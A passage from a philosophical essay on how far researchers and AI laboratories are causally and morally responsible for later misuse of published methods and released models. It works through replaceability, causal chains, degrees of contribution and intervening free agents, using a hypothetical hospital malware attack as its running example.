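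The rate of harm is unlikely to be steady, though. A method that arrives while hospitals still run old software will do more damage than one that arrives after they have replaced it. Defenders also learn of the method earlier, and if they use the extra time well, they may prevent more attacks later than the early publication caused. If a harm is one that nobody recovers from, bringing it forward by a year means everyone loses the year they would have had before it.

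Timing also affects who can do the harm. From October 16 until publication, Anthropic had the core of an algorithm that outsiders did not have. Had the method been dangerous, Anthropic could have kept it in-house, sold access to it, or published it after warning the people at risk. A rival who would have discovered a method is therefore not necessarily a rival who would have published it, and a stranger with no laboratory of his own needs somebody to publish. (The same questions of timing and access arise when companies release one comparable model after another.)

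None of this affects whether the paper contributed to the harm. It did if the criminals used what they learned from it, whether the next paper with the same finding appeared a year or an hour later.

### From sole source to graduate course

The 3-SAT algorithm spread within days. On October 26, OpenAI's paper was the only public source. By October 28, both laboratories' papers were public, along with simpler proofs by O'Donnell and Kintali, and Computational Complexity recommended starting with O'Donnell's. On October 29 and 30, Tulsyan and Majdoddin separately calculated how large a formula must be before Anthropic's algorithm is worth using. Majdoddin, who worked with Claude models, reduced the threshold for one version of the problem from 2^33858 clauses to about 2^420, which is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The algorithm is a safe example because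 it has no practical use, harmful or beneficial.

By late November, the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was teaching material. *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Siggy, 2026) outlined it on a hobby blog, working from a graduate-level account. A week later, Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had written an elementary, self-contained proof in 18 pages, with ChatGPT's help in exploring definitions and approaches. Textbooks take longer to update. Bill Gasarch, Fortnow's co-blogger, had just published a book with Erik Demaine and Mohammad Hajiaghayi that covers results that depend on the hypothesis, and Fortnow called it badly timed.

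Now pretend that the algorithm is dangerous, and let the outcome be that some outsider uses it by the end of the year. When OpenAI published, this could still have failed to happen because nobody had published an explanation. The first paper therefore meets Nefsky's condition. (If Anthropic's paper had been certain to appear the next day, OpenAI's would have met the condition only for a narrower outcome, such as an outsider using the algorithm that same evening.)

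A tenth restatement, published in December, repeats an explanation that is already available in nine places. The outsider is sure to find one of the nine, so a lack of explanations can no longer prevent the outcome. The tenth restatement therefore fails the condition, even though its mathematics is the same as the first paper's.

Nye and colleagues discuss a case from Nefsky that has the same structure. Three people come across two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 each and gives no change. One person has a $5 bill, another a $10 bill and the third a quarter. The two bills together buy three bars, and adding the quarter doesn't buy a fourth. The person with the quarter has little or no reason to put it in.

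Restatements are rarely exact copies. An outsider who cannot follow OpenAI's paper may manage an elementary proof, so it matters whether anyone has written one. Mazor and Pass's paper would then meet the condition, even though it came a month late and everyone in the field already knew the result. "It was already public" is therefore a good excuse for a restatement only if the earlier versions left the reader with no more work to do. With a dangerous method, the person who turns a difficult paper into working code could matter more than whoever wrote the paper.

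Even a publication that only repeats a known method can be part of the cause of harm, if the outsider who does the harm happens to learn the method from it.

### When the other contributors are machines

Nefsky's condition refers to a lack of acts. Fanciullo asks how the condition applies when the other contributions come from mechanisms, which do not act. This is now a realistic question for research, because an AI model found Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm.

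Fanciullo begins with the ten thousand people who can each pour a pint of water into a cart for the thirsty. In *One Mechanism*, you are the only person there, and a single machine will release either all of the other 9,999 pints or none. You are as confident that it will release them as you would be in the original case that enough people would pour. Your pint seems pointless either way. If the machine releases the other pints, nobody would notice yours, and if it doesn't, yours provides only a drop each. Yet the thirsty may go without relief because there is too little water, so Nefsky's condition seems to recommend pouring.

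Nefsky could reply that a machine releasing water is not acting, so the relief cannot fail for lack of *acts* by the machine. Fanciullo tests this reply with *9,999 Mechanisms*, in which separate machines each release a pint or don't, with the same odds as the people they replace. The reply implies that you have a good reason to pour alongside people but none alongside machines, although your pint would play the same part in both cases. The reply still implies that you have no reason to pour in *Raised Stakes*, where everyone else on earth will die without enough water.

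*One Mechanism* has a close parallel in research. Suppose a large laboratory will either publish a complete method or keep all of it secret, and a student has one small piece of it. The student's paper adds nothing if the laboratory publishes, and the piece is useless alone if it doesn't. The harm might still not happen for lack of publications, so the student's paper seems to meet Nefsky's condition, but it is hard to see what holding the paper back would achieve. A better question for the student is whether there is a realistic chance that other people will publish enough of the remaining pieces, but not this one.

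The example of the separate machines is more relevant to knowledge that would arrive anyway. Suppose an AI system and a human rival are equally likely to publish a researcher's method next month. Either publication would substitute equally well for the researcher's own paper, so the reason for holding back should not depend on which of them it is. Fanciullo thinks what matters is how likely the other contributions are, and that seems right here.

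Fanciullo offers one more case for readers who think that machines are different. In *Slips on Water*, the other people do not intend to help, but the floor is slippery and each of them may fall and spill a pint into the cart. Spilling is still an act of adding water, though unintentional, so Nefsky's condition applies to these people as it does to the willing ones. Yet the case seems closer to the one with machines. Fanciullo tentatively suggests that a reason to contribute depends on whether the others intend to contribute, but admits that this appeals to intuition and is not conclusive.

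The suggestion is much less convincing for harms than for rescues, where it may hold because people can think of themselves as working together. Hardly any researcher who publishes a method intends its later misuse, just as few drivers intend to warm the planet. A driver still has a reason to pollute less even when other drivers give the climate no thought. Whatever the cases show about reasons, Fanciullo accepts that your pint makes the same causal contribution whether people or machines supply the rest. A paper can likewise contribute to a harm even if a machine would soon have supplied the same knowledge.

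### Copies, substitutes and original work

Diffusion, the spread of a method through copying, teaching, reimplementation and recombination, makes the method part of more sufficient sets. If fifty companies build on one architecture, the architecture is part of the cause of any harm that depends on a capability it gave to any of their systems. Diffusion also gives people more places to learn the method, so they depend less on any one source.

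Majdoddin's paper shows both effects. A slightly modified version of Anthropic's algorithm also refutes a conjecture about Max-3-SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible when no setting satisfies them all. Majdoddin notes that either laboratory's refutation would have been enough to overturn the Max-3-SAT conjecture, though neither laboratory's paper mentions that conjecture. Majdoddin's derivation uses Anthropic's algorithm, so Anthropic's work is part of the result, while OpenAI's was available as a backup, as Model B was in the hospital attack.

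Some later results depend even less on a particular source. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, used the new algorithms to show that an ordinary computer can imitate an idealized machine that guesses correctly, and can do so in fewer steps than anyone had proved possible before October. The central theorem turns any fast enough algorithm for a family of problems related to 3-SAT into a faster simulation, so it hardly matters which laboratory supplied the algorithm.

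These substitutes differ in kind. Someone who learns the algorithm from O'Donnell's exposition could have learned it from Kintali's, so neither exposition necessarily affects what that reader does. But O'Donnell was explaining an existing refutation, and the exposition would not exist without the laboratories' papers. It therefore does not support the claim that someone else would have published the method first. Only an independent discovery, like Anthropic's, can support that claim for OpenAI's paper.

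As a method spreads, the original paper may become part of the causal history of more and more later harms, while any single copy of it becomes unnecessary because others are available. Whether the original made a difference to those harms depends on who would have found the method without it, and how soon.

### Companies that publish little

Many AI companies hardly take part in this process. John Ioannidis, who studies scientific practice at Stanford University, and colleagues looked for papers from 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies valued at more than $1 billion) that existed between 1998 and 2025. More than half had no paper on which someone at the company was first or corresponding author, the usual signs of having led the work, according to 许 (2026), *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, a news report in the Chinese newspaper *China Science Daily*.

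The others had 2,077 papers between them, including 688 preprints (released before peer review). The most prominent 5 percent of companies received over 90 percent of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40 percent. Even at OpenAI, which had about 4,500 employees, only eight people had published five or more qualifying papers.

Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, told the newspaper that one explanation is that AI companies often gain little by disclosing their findings, whereas drug companies can protect published findings with patents. Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, said that Google's 2017 transformer paper had become a cautionary tale because Google patented parts of the technology but nobody pays for it.

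These figures do not show that methods have stopped spreading. The team did not count blog posts or technical reports, which many companies use to announce models and share code and data. Its sample of start-ups also leaves out established companies such as Google. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, argued that where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough code, data or weights for others to check and build on. The gains from shared methods that Mertens and colleagues measured also suggest that methods were still spreading, at least until early 2025.

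When companies do keep methods secret, fewer outsiders can use them and fewer substitutes exist, so each published paper is more likely to make a difference. But a company can still use a secret method in its own products and cause harm with it. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the newspaper that both published and secret AI research may speed up the development of models that cause serious social and safety problems.

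Secrecy also makes the replaceability argument harder to check. Physicists who held back papers on nuclear fission in 1939 and 1940 could not be sure what foreign laboratories already knew, and a researcher at an AI company today can rarely see what competitors have in-house. Several competitors may well have found the same method, but if they all keep it secret, none of them would have published it.

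## Whether contribution fades with time and the number of steps

*Attention Is All You Need* came out in 2017. If someone uses a language model to attack a hospital in 2030, thirteen years, several generations of software and models, and many people's decisions will separate the paper from the attack. Calling the paper a remote contribution can mean that many years passed, that many events came in between, or that the chain of events could easily have been interrupted.

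Long delays, many steps and reliance on luck often occur together, but each can occur without the others. A flaw in a shared software library can go unexploited for ten years until one person uses it, so the harm comes after a long time but very few steps. A team of AI agents can take a new technique through several steps, from paper to working code to live use, in an afternoon. A short, quick chain of events may still depend on luck.

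### Elapsed time

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that distance in time has no moral importance in itself. Suppose a man leaves broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, and a hundred years later it cuts a child. He has harmed that child, who would have been unhurt if he had buried the glass. It makes no difference that the child did not exist when he left it there. Parfit compared distance in time to distance in space. Someone who shoots an arrow into a distant wood and wounds a stranger cannot use the distance as an excuse.

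Time seems to matter because distant harms are usually harder to predict and others have longer to prevent them. Parfit argued that people who discount future harms by a fixed percentage a year should instead account for the uncertainty directly. At 5 percent a year, one death next year would count for more than a billion deaths in 500 years, even if the later deaths were just as certain.

Parfit used the glass to discuss how much harms matter, but it is also a good test of how much an act contributes to them. The glass is as much a part of the child's injury after a hundred years as it would have been the next morning. Model weights are a lot like the glass, since a file that someone downloads today will work the same way in ten years. A paper is less like it, because it stops contributing to later harms once developers replace its method, however soon that happens.

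### Whether a contributor to a contributor contributes to the result

Model A's makers used a certain paper, and the attacker used Model A, so the paper seems to have contributed to the attack. This inference is safe if causation is *transitive*, meaning that if one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the first also causes the third. "Taller than" is a transitive relation, unlike "touching".

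In *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, Hitchcock (2001) uses two well-known stories to argue that causation is not transitive. In one, which Hitchcock credits to Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but the boulder did not cause the hiker to survive. In the other, from Michael McDermott, a dog bites a terrorist's right hand shortly before he is due to set off a bomb, so he pushes the button with his left hand and the bomb explodes. The bite caused him to push with his left hand, and that push caused the explosion, but the bite did not cause the explosion.

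*Two Concepts of Causation*, by Hall, gives another example. Billy sees Suzy about to throw a rock at a window and runs to stop her, but he trips over a tree root and she breaks it. He would have stopped her if he hadn't tripped, and he wouldn't have tripped if he hadn't set out to stop her. If causation is transitive, Billy's attempt to stop Suzy was one of the causes of the window breaking.

All of these cases have counterparts in AI. Model A's safeguards, which Lewis's early account counts as a cause of the attack, are in Billy's position. The boulder is like a paper that reveals a flaw in hospital software. A hospital's staff read the paper and fix the flaw, so the hospital survives an attack that copied the paper's method. The paper can't be credited with saving the hospital from a threat it had created. The dog bite is like a paper reporting that a popular training library runs slowly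 on new chips, which leads Model A's makers to switch to another library that does the same job. The paper affected how they built the model, and the model was part of the attack, but the paper was not part of the attack.

Hitchcock uses simple equations to show what goes wrong with the dog. Let D be 1 if the dog bites and 0 if it doesn't. Let P be 0 if the terrorist does not push the button, 1 if he pushes it with his right hand, and 2 if he pushes it with his left. Then

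P = 1 + D, and the bomb explodes if P is 1 or 2.

The bite changes P from 1 to 2, but only a change to 0 would have stopped the explosion. Similarly, suppose the hospital malware needs a model that scores at least 50 on some coding test. If a paper raised Model A's score from 40 to 60, the attack relied on that improvement, so the paper contributed to the attack. If it raised the score from 60 to 70, it contributed to the model but not to the attack.

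Hitchcock's treatment of backups suggests how the transformer paper differs from the dog. A defender of publication might liken the two because, without the paper, Model A's makers would have used some other architecture, so the paper only settled which one they used. But suppose a trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands by to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The victim would have died either way, but *given that the supervisor did not shoot*, the victim would have lived if the trainee had not shot either. This is why the trainee's shot is a cause. In the same way, given that nobody supplied another architecture, Model A would not have worked without the one in the paper. This reasoning does not extend to the dog, because even given that the terrorist did not use his right hand, there is no reason to think he would have kept his left hand off the button if the dog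 had left him alone.

Broadbent (2010) points out in *Causes of causes* that the test's results depend on which events one represents as separate variables, and that it is very hard to state rules for choosing them.

Wright's NESS test also has a problem with long chains, because Wright treats an indirect cause as the start of a chain of direct ones. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, shows that this leads to an absurd result. Two assassins aim at a victim, and the first is slightly faster. If the first does not shoot, the second's bullet hits. Each step from the first assassin's inaction to the death passes the test, so *not* shooting counts as a cause of death. By the same reasoning, a laboratory's keeping Model A private would be a cause of the attack that followed with Model B. Beckers therefore requires that some alternative action would not have caused the outcome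 along the same path or any part of it. Shooting would have killed the victim along a shorter stretch of the same path, so not shooting no longer counts as a cause. For the same reason, neither does keeping Model A private.

Some philosophers keep transitivity and accept the odd results. In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2000) describes the structure that the stories share, in which Black makes a move, Red answers it with a better one, and Red wins. Lewis thinks Black's move did help to cause Red's victory, and that it seems not to have helped partly because moves like that usually help Black and partly because Red would have won anyway. Lewis adds that historians trace causal chains link by link, because over long periods nobody can know what would have happened without some early event. This is good advice about evidence, since it is far easier to find out which methods a model used than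 to work out what AI would look like if nobody had published them. But a historian can trace a chain and still check that each link passed on something the next one needed.

Hall thinks the word "cause" covers two relations. One is *dependence*, where the later event would not have happened without the earlier one. The other is *production*, where the earlier event helps bring about the later one through a continuous series of events. Only production is transitive. Billy did nothing to produce the broken window, but a design used in a model that writes malware does help produce the malware. The usual chain from paper to model to misuse therefore counts as causal whether one follows Hitchcock, Lewis or Hall.

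Broadbent proposes a test that is harder to satisfy, under which an event is a cause only if it would not have happened had its effect not happened. If the hospital had escaped attack, the attacker would probably have changed his mind and the paper would still exist, so the paper fails the test. The release of Model A fails for the same reason, as do most things that make a later crime possible. Broadbent uses "cause" in a selective sense, in which people pick out one or two conditions from many. Membership in a sufficient set is not selective, so a paper can belong to one without being what anyone would name as *the* cause.

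Broadbent's explanation of why distant causes seem not to count is more helpful. The longer a causal chain is, the easier it is to suspect that one of its events would have happened anyway. The proverb about a kingdom that falls for want of a horseshoe nail is persuasive because it includes no spare horse or second messenger. In research, there is usually plenty of other work that could have taken a given paper's place.

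### Moore's view that causes weaken along a chain

A paper might be part of an attack and still be a smaller part than the model or the attacker. Michael Moore, an American legal philosopher, holds that causation comes in degrees and weakens as it passes along a chain. Beebee and Kaiserman quote his example. A match's dryness is 20 percent of the cause of its lighting. Its lighting is 40 percent of the cause of someone dropping it, the drop is 40 percent of the cause of the match landing in a beaker, and the landing is 50 percent of the cause of an explosion. Multiplying these gives

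0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.016,

so the dryness was 1.6 percent of the cause of the explosion.

Moore first attributed the weakening to the number of events in the chain. Beebee and Kaiserman object that nobody has a consistent way to count them. A burning fuse can be one event, or three if each third of the fuse counts separately. The hospital attack can also be one event, or a download, a modification, a piece of code, an email and a careless click.

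Even a good way of counting might give the wrong answers. Beebee and Kaiserman compare two bombers. The first lights a fuse that burns extremely slowly, and the bomb kills the victim days later. The second lights a fuse that is mostly fireproof and soon goes out, but seconds later lightning strikes the bomb and sets it off. The second death came much sooner, yet lighting the fuse seems to have contributed less to it. The contribution in this pair depends on how likely the death was once the fuse was lit.

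Moore later said that the number of events is only a rough guide. A cause usually weakens along a chain because other causes join it at each stage, as the landing in the beaker needed something explosive to be there. This view is better and avoids the problem of the fuse, since dividing a fuse into thirds adds no new causes. But Moore does not explain where the percentages come from, so nobody can check whether a paper's share of a later attack is 20 percent or 1.6 percent.

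### Measuring a share

Beebee and Kaiserman supply a measure. They begin with a set of causes that were together just sufficient for an effect, and ask how close each one came to being sufficient by itself. The share of a cause Xᵢ in an effect Y is

P(Y | Xᵢ) / [P(Y | X₁) + P(Y | X₂) + … + P(Y | Xₙ)]

where P(Y | Xᵢ) is the probability of the effect given that cause and the background conditions, and the sum covers every cause in the set. The shares always add up to one. In their example, a very drunk driver crashes in light rain. If the probability of a crash was 0.9 given the drunkenness and 0.2 given the rain, the drunkenness has a share of 0.82 and the rain 0.18.

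In an invented case, an attack has three causes: a paper that describes a method, a developer's work on a model that uses it, and an attacker's decision to strike. Given only the paper, the probability of the attack was 0.3, because perhaps no developer would have used the method or no attacker would have come along. Given only the developer's work, or only the attacker's decision, it was 0.6. The three probabilities add up to 1.5, so the paper's share is 0.3/1.5, or 0.2, and the other two causes have 0.4 each. The paper's share is smaller because more still had to go right for the attacker after the paper appeared. The measure does not depend on how long that took.

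If several rivals were close to publishing the same method, the probability of the attack given the paper would still be 0.3. The figures for the developer and the attacker would rise, because they allow for the possibility that the method never appears, and the rivals make that less likely. If both figures rise to 0.8, the paper's share falls to 0.3/1.9, or about 0.16. As long as the paper's own figure stays at 0.3, its share can't fall below 0.13, because the other two figures can't exceed 1. The paper also stays in the set, since the developer actually learned the method from it.

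Beebee and Kaiserman discuss a worker who tightens a screw on a tank. If dozens of others could have done the job and inspectors check every screw, the worker contributes very little to the threat the tank later poses. If only one specialist could have done it, and noticed the loose screw by chance, the contribution may be large. They conclude that the kind of job doesn't by itself make a contribution small. The same goes for kinds of research. An architecture paper with no equivalent could contribute more to a harm than the release of a model that has many equivalents.

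I would use these shares only to compare causes on a fixed list, because each share depends on which other causes are listed. Adding the attacker's removal of the safeguards as a fourth cause, with a probability of 0.6, raises the total to 2.1 and lowers the paper's share from 0.2 to 0.14, although the attack is the same. The probabilities are also guesses in most real cases. Beebee and Kaiserman accept this and say they are offering a theory, not an instruction manual.

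Gunnemyr describes fragile chains without assigning shares. An act can make an outcome more *secure*, meaning closer to happening or further from not happening, without determining whether it happens. A second clear explanation of a dangerous method could do this by leaving fewer ways for an attack to fail.

### Two objections to degrees

According to Beebee and Kaiserman, the philosopher of law Victor Tadros accepts that it matters whether a person contributed to a threat, but denies that contributing more makes them *liable* to more harm. A person is liable to harm, in this sense, when others may harm them to avert the threat without wronging them. Tadros supports this view with pairs of cases in which one person contributed more than another, and asks whether there is a stronger reason to kill the person who contributed more.

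Beebee and Kaiserman worry that readers of such cases may be judging blame rather than liability. Suppose two people each start a forest fire on purpose, and by luck one fire goes out before it does much harm. Both may be equally blameworthy, but only the arsonist whose fire kept burning is liable to be harmed for the sake of the victims. Beebee and Kaiserman do not try to refute Tadros, though, and take no position on whether degrees of contribution matter to liability. If Tadros is right, the shares of 0.2 and 0.4 could both be accurate and still give no reason to treat the paper's authors more leniently than the developer.

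Carolina Sartorio's more basic objection is that causation has no degrees at all. One could rank causes by how close they came to being necessary for the effect or to being sufficient for it, and the two rankings sometimes disagree. Suppose that a paper contains the only known method for building a certain kind of model, that any of a hundred people might now misuse the model, and that one of them uses it in an attack. The paper was close to necessary for the attack but nowhere near sufficient. The attacker's decision was close to sufficient, but it wasn't necessary, because someone else would probably have carried out an attack. Sartorio concludes that there is no single quantity of causal contribution to measure.

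Beebee and Kaiserman reply that there may be two quantities, both coherent. That seems the better conclusion, but if both matter to responsibility and they rank the paper's authors and the attacker differently, there may be no answer to which of them contributed more.

### What people judge

Psychologists have studied how ordinary people make these judgments. In *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation*, Grinfeld, Lagnado and colleagues (2020) cite earlier work for the claim that people generally bear more responsibility for the direct results of their actions than for results at the end of a long chain. They illustrate this with the legal case Regina v. Faulkner. In their telling, a lit match sets fire to a cask of rum on a ship, the ship burns, and the loss ruins an insurance executive, who commits suicide. But this chain is fragile as well as long, since a change in any one of many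 circumstances would have prevented the suicide.

Their own experiments are about fragility. They call a cause *robust* if its effect would still have followed under many background conditions. In the first experiment, 102 people watched animations of a player throwing a dart. The ring the dart hit decided whether a computer rolled one, two or three dice, and a total of six or more won. One die wins in 1 roll out of 6, two dice in 26 out of 36, and three in 206 out of 216. Participants judged the player more responsible for a win, and more of a cause of it, when the throw had earned more dice, even when the dice came to exactly six each time. However, extra dice make a win more probable as well as more robust, so this experiment could not separate the two.

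The second experiment compared footballers who scored equally often from free kicks. Some curled the ball around the defenders, while others shot straight at them and scored only if the defenders happened to move. Participants gave more credit for the curled shots in two of the three versions. In the other version, which had 20 participants, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

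In the third, 20 students judged job candidates who had passed an exam on one of two possible topics. Three days of study divided between the topics gave a 50 percent chance of passing whichever came up. Three days on one topic gave 70 percent on that topic and 30 percent on the other, which also averages 50. Other candidates had studied for five days. On a scale of 1 to 100, the students gave an average responsibility of 70 to candidates who had studied both topics and 53 to those who had studied only the topic that came up. (Ratings also fell when a manager had overridden the computer's choice of topic, so other people's decisions may matter too.)

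The fourth experiment used 60 students and instead asked half of them how far the candidate's studying had *caused* the result. This reversed the order, with candidates who had studied both topics rated 64 and those who had studied only the right one rated 76. Grinfeld and colleagues suggest that people judge responsibility from the candidate's position before the exam, when the topic was unknown, but judge causal strength by the topic that came up.

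Some of the effect of a chain's length may therefore be due to its fragility. But none of these experiments varied the number of steps or the years between an act and its result, and most had small samples. The main findings also concern people who succeeded at what they were aiming for, whereas a researcher whose method ends up in malware usually had a different aim.

Larger studies would not settle how much a paper contributes to a distant harm. Ratings show how people use words such as "cause" and "responsible", and the fourth experiment shows that changing the word can reverse the ranking. Deciding which ranking should guide blame requires an argument about what blame is for. People may also leave out a distant cause only because it is not salient. As Hall remarks, nobody mentions the Big Bang when asked what caused today's snowfall, but that does not show that it wasn't a cause.

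Such studies do bear on the stories about the boulder and the dog, which are persuasive only if readers share the author's reaction. Hall informally polled people about another story, in which a fighter pilot shoots down an enemy who would otherwise have stopped a bombing raid hundreds of miles away, and they disagreed a good deal about whether the pilot was a cause of the bombing.

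## Whether another person's free choice ends responsibility

The hospital lost its computers because a man decided to attack it. He was an *intervening agent*, someone whose own choice comes between an earlier act and the harm. He knew what he was doing, nobody forced him, and he could have stopped at any point. Many people would say he alone is responsible for the attack, however much he relied on Model A.

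The best-known statement of this idea is in *Causation in the Law* (second edition, 1985), where the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré set out the principle that a "free, deliberate and informed" human act "negatives causal connection". In an example from Kaiserman's *Against Accomplice Liability* (2021), someone plants a bomb outside a victim's house and lights the fuse, but a gust of wind puts it out. A passing arsonist deliberately relights it, and the victim dies. The bomber is not guilty of murder, even though the victim would have lived if the bomber had stayed at home.

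### Two versions of the claim

The principle could mean that planting the bomb was no longer a cause of the death once the arsonist stepped in. It could also mean that planting the bomb was still a cause, but the bomber is not responsible for the death.

The first version is hard to reconcile with sufficient sets. Model A generated the attacker's malware, and the model's release belongs to a sufficient set only because he decided to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* points out that Hart and Honoré themselves accepted a test much like Wright's. Under that test, someone who sells a killer his gun is a cause of the death, even if the killer could easily have found another gun. Yet Hart and Honoré were reluctant to treat such help as straightforwardly causal.

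They did have a reply to people who think the reluctance has nothing to do with causation. Courts usually ask whether the defendant contributed to the harm, and then whether it was the right kind of contribution. Hart and Honoré used the name "causal minimalists" for those, such as Wright, who regard only the first question as causal and the second as mostly a matter of policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this doesn't follow. Courts choose to require a contribution, but whether someone contributed is still a matter of fact. When courts also require a particular kind of contribution, they may likewise be picking out a real causal difference. This seems right, but it does little for the first version, because stabbing someone and supplying the knife are both contributions, even though there may well be a real difference between them.

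Wright shows how easily the two questions are confused. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Torts* (1934), an influential summary of American law, a defendant's conduct had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm. Courts were to consider, among other things, whether the harm looked highly extraordinary in hindsight, and whether the defendant had merely created a situation that was harmless until other forces acted on it. In 1948 the Institute kept the second consideration but moved the first elsewhere, explaining that the strangeness of a chain of events has nothing to do with whether the conduct caused the harm. Model weights do nothing until somebody runs them, so a court could use the second consideration to treat a release as a less substantial factor. By the Institute's reasoning, though, the need for somebody else to act doesn't show that the release played no part.

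The philosopher Alan Gewirth relied on something closer to the second version in *Are There Any Absolute Rights?* (1981). He imagines terrorists who threaten to blow up a city unless a man named Abrams tortures his mother to death. Gewirth thinks that Abrams must refuse and is not responsible for the deaths that follow, because of the *principle of the intervening action*, which Pomona College's course notes *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022) quote in full. The principle applies when one person's act is causally connected to a harm, but a second person acts in between. If the second person knows the relevant circumstances and either intends the harm or causes it recklessly, the first person is not morally responsible. Gewirth argues that the second act is the more direct cause and, unlike the first, is sufficient for the harm as it actually occurs.

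Neither reason is convincing in the hospital case. The attacker's decision came closer in time to the harm than the release did, but that does not make it a larger contribution. His decision was also not sufficient for the harm, because he needed a capable model.

Green (2007), in *Gewirth's absolutism*, tests the principle by changing what the terrorists want. Suppose they ask Abrams for something much less important than his mother's life, such as his watch, and he refuses. The terrorists still choose freely to destroy the city, so under the principle Abrams bears no responsibility, which seems far too lenient. Green also asks what happens if Abrams gives in to the original demand and tortures his mother. The last free act is then his own, so the principle seems to make him completely responsible, as if the threat hardly mattered. A laboratory that could prevent a serious attack by delaying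 a release for a week is in much the same position as Abrams with his watch, and the attacker's free choice is a poor excuse for not delaying.

### Contributing through someone else's choice

Kaiserman offers an explanation of why free choices seem to break a causal chain. A gun trader sells a gun to a man she knows wants to kill someone, and he kills them. Her sale was not enough to bring about the death, since he could have lost the gun or changed his mind. So she did not cause the death by herself, but she contributed to causing it, along with his skill and intentions.

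On this view, when lawyers ask whether a second person broke the chain of causation, they are really asking whether the first person left the second any reasonable alternative. If a gangster threatens to kill a man unless he injures a stranger, the threat is sufficient for the injury, assuming that nobody can be expected to give up his life. Handing the man a knife is not sufficient, because he can put it down. Older English judgments fit this pattern. Judges found the chain unbroken when the second person's act was "inevitable", or when anyone of ordinary prudence would have done the same, and they found it broken when the act was unreasonable. Shakespeare's Iago, who lies to Othello until Othello kills his wife, is a hard case because it isn't clear how much choice Othello had left. Even if Othello could have acted otherwise, Iago contributed to her death.

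The attacker's freedom therefore limits the laboratory's responsibility without ending it. Kaiserman holds that people who freely and culpably contribute to a harm are partially responsible for it, to a degree that depends on the size of their contribution. The gun trader contributes less where guns are on sale everywhere, and a release similarly contributes less when it has many equivalents. The trader's responsibility does not reduce the killer's, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided between them.

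The criminal law holds some people responsible for what others freely choose to do. In *State v. Tally*, an American case from 1894, four brothers rode to the next town to kill a man, and Tally stopped a telegraph operator from warning him. The brothers acted freely, and nobody could prove that the warning would have saved the man. The court still found Tally guilty of murder as an accomplice because he had taken away a chance of survival. But Tally knew about a particular murder and wanted to help it happen, whereas a researcher who publishes a method usually knows of no crime.

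Blomberg, in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, goes further than Kaiserman, arguing that the earlier person can be fully to blame. In Blomberg's example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered someone Omar loved, and that Omar believes the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, thinking there is an 80 percent chance that Mouzone will die as a result. Omar feels a desire for revenge that he could resist, freely decides to act on it, and shoots Mouzone dead.

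Blomberg compares this with a case in which Stringer fires the gun himself, again with an 80 percent chance of killing Mouzone. In both cases Stringer directly controls only a movement of his own body, his lips or his trigger finger, and that movement causes the death in roughly the way he intended and foresaw. If Stringer is fully to blame when the intermediate step is a bullet, Blomberg sees no reason to blame him less when it is Omar, who is also fully to blame. Blomberg knows of no legal system that would hold Stringer liable for the killing and accepts that there may be policy reasons for this, but rejects the rule as a moral principle.

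The argument works only if people can be to blame for results that depend partly on luck. Readers who think we are to blame only for our choices will reject it, but they must also say that Stringer is not to blame for the death when he pulls the trigger himself. Readers who hold the ordinary view that he is to blame will find Blomberg's conclusion harder to reject.

The argument doesn't cover most AI research, because Stringer intends the killing. The AI counterpart would be someone who posts a model with its safeguards removed because he hopes a stranger will use it to attack a hospital. Blomberg thinks it plausible that people can also be blameworthy, though less than fully, for wrongdoing they bring about through recklessness or negligence, but concentrates on intended cases. The example refutes the claim that a free choice always ends the responsibility of people who acted earlier, but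 it does not show that a laboratory with good intentions is responsible for what a criminal does.

### When the later act is the danger that made the earlier one wrong

Under American tort law, if an act was careless because another person might respond to it in a certain way, that response does not excuse the careless person. The second *Restatement of Torts* (1965) applies this rule even when the response is a crime. For example, a hotel that leaves its guests' keys on an unattended desk cannot defend itself by saying that the thief chose to steal.

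Suppose a laboratory released Model A without checking whether it could write malware, a test any competent laboratory would have run. Skipping the test was careless because somebody might use the model to write malware, so an attacker's choice to do that does not excuse the laboratory. Now suppose the laboratory tested the model properly, and its only wrong was to train it on patients' private records. If an attacker uses the model to write malware, the laboratory still owes something to the patients, but it can reasonably say that the attack was the attacker's doing, because the attack had nothing to do with privacy.

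If the makers did nothing wrong, they hardly need the free-choice argument, because they can say that they acted properly and somebody else abused what they made. The argument therefore has a smaller role than its popularity suggests. It matters mainly when an act was wrong for a reason unconnected with the later misuse.

Other people's freedom may also affect whether an act is careless in the first place. People can usually assume that others will obey the law, which is why shops sell kitchen knives to strangers. This assumption weakens as misuse becomes easier to predict and its consequences get worse. How far it protects researchers depends on what they could have known.

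In *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, Bazargan-Forward (2016) argues that the earlier person's position makes the later person's conduct worse when the earlier act was wrong only because it risked enabling a wrong. By going ahead, the attacker makes the laboratory accountable for the damage to the hospital, and so he wrongs the laboratory as well as the patients. Most philosophers who write about intervening agents ask instead whether the later person's choice makes the earlier person's conduct less bad.

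Bazargan-Forward thinks this affects who should pay compensation and who is liable to defensive harm. If the laboratory pays for the hospital's repairs, for instance, it seems to have a moral claim to recover the money from the attacker, while he has no similar claim against the laboratory. The view still requires the laboratory to be accountable, since otherwise the attacker would not have made it accountable for anything. A claim against an anonymous attacker may be worth nothing in practice, and then the laboratory bears the cost.

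### A criminal, a careless developer and an AI system

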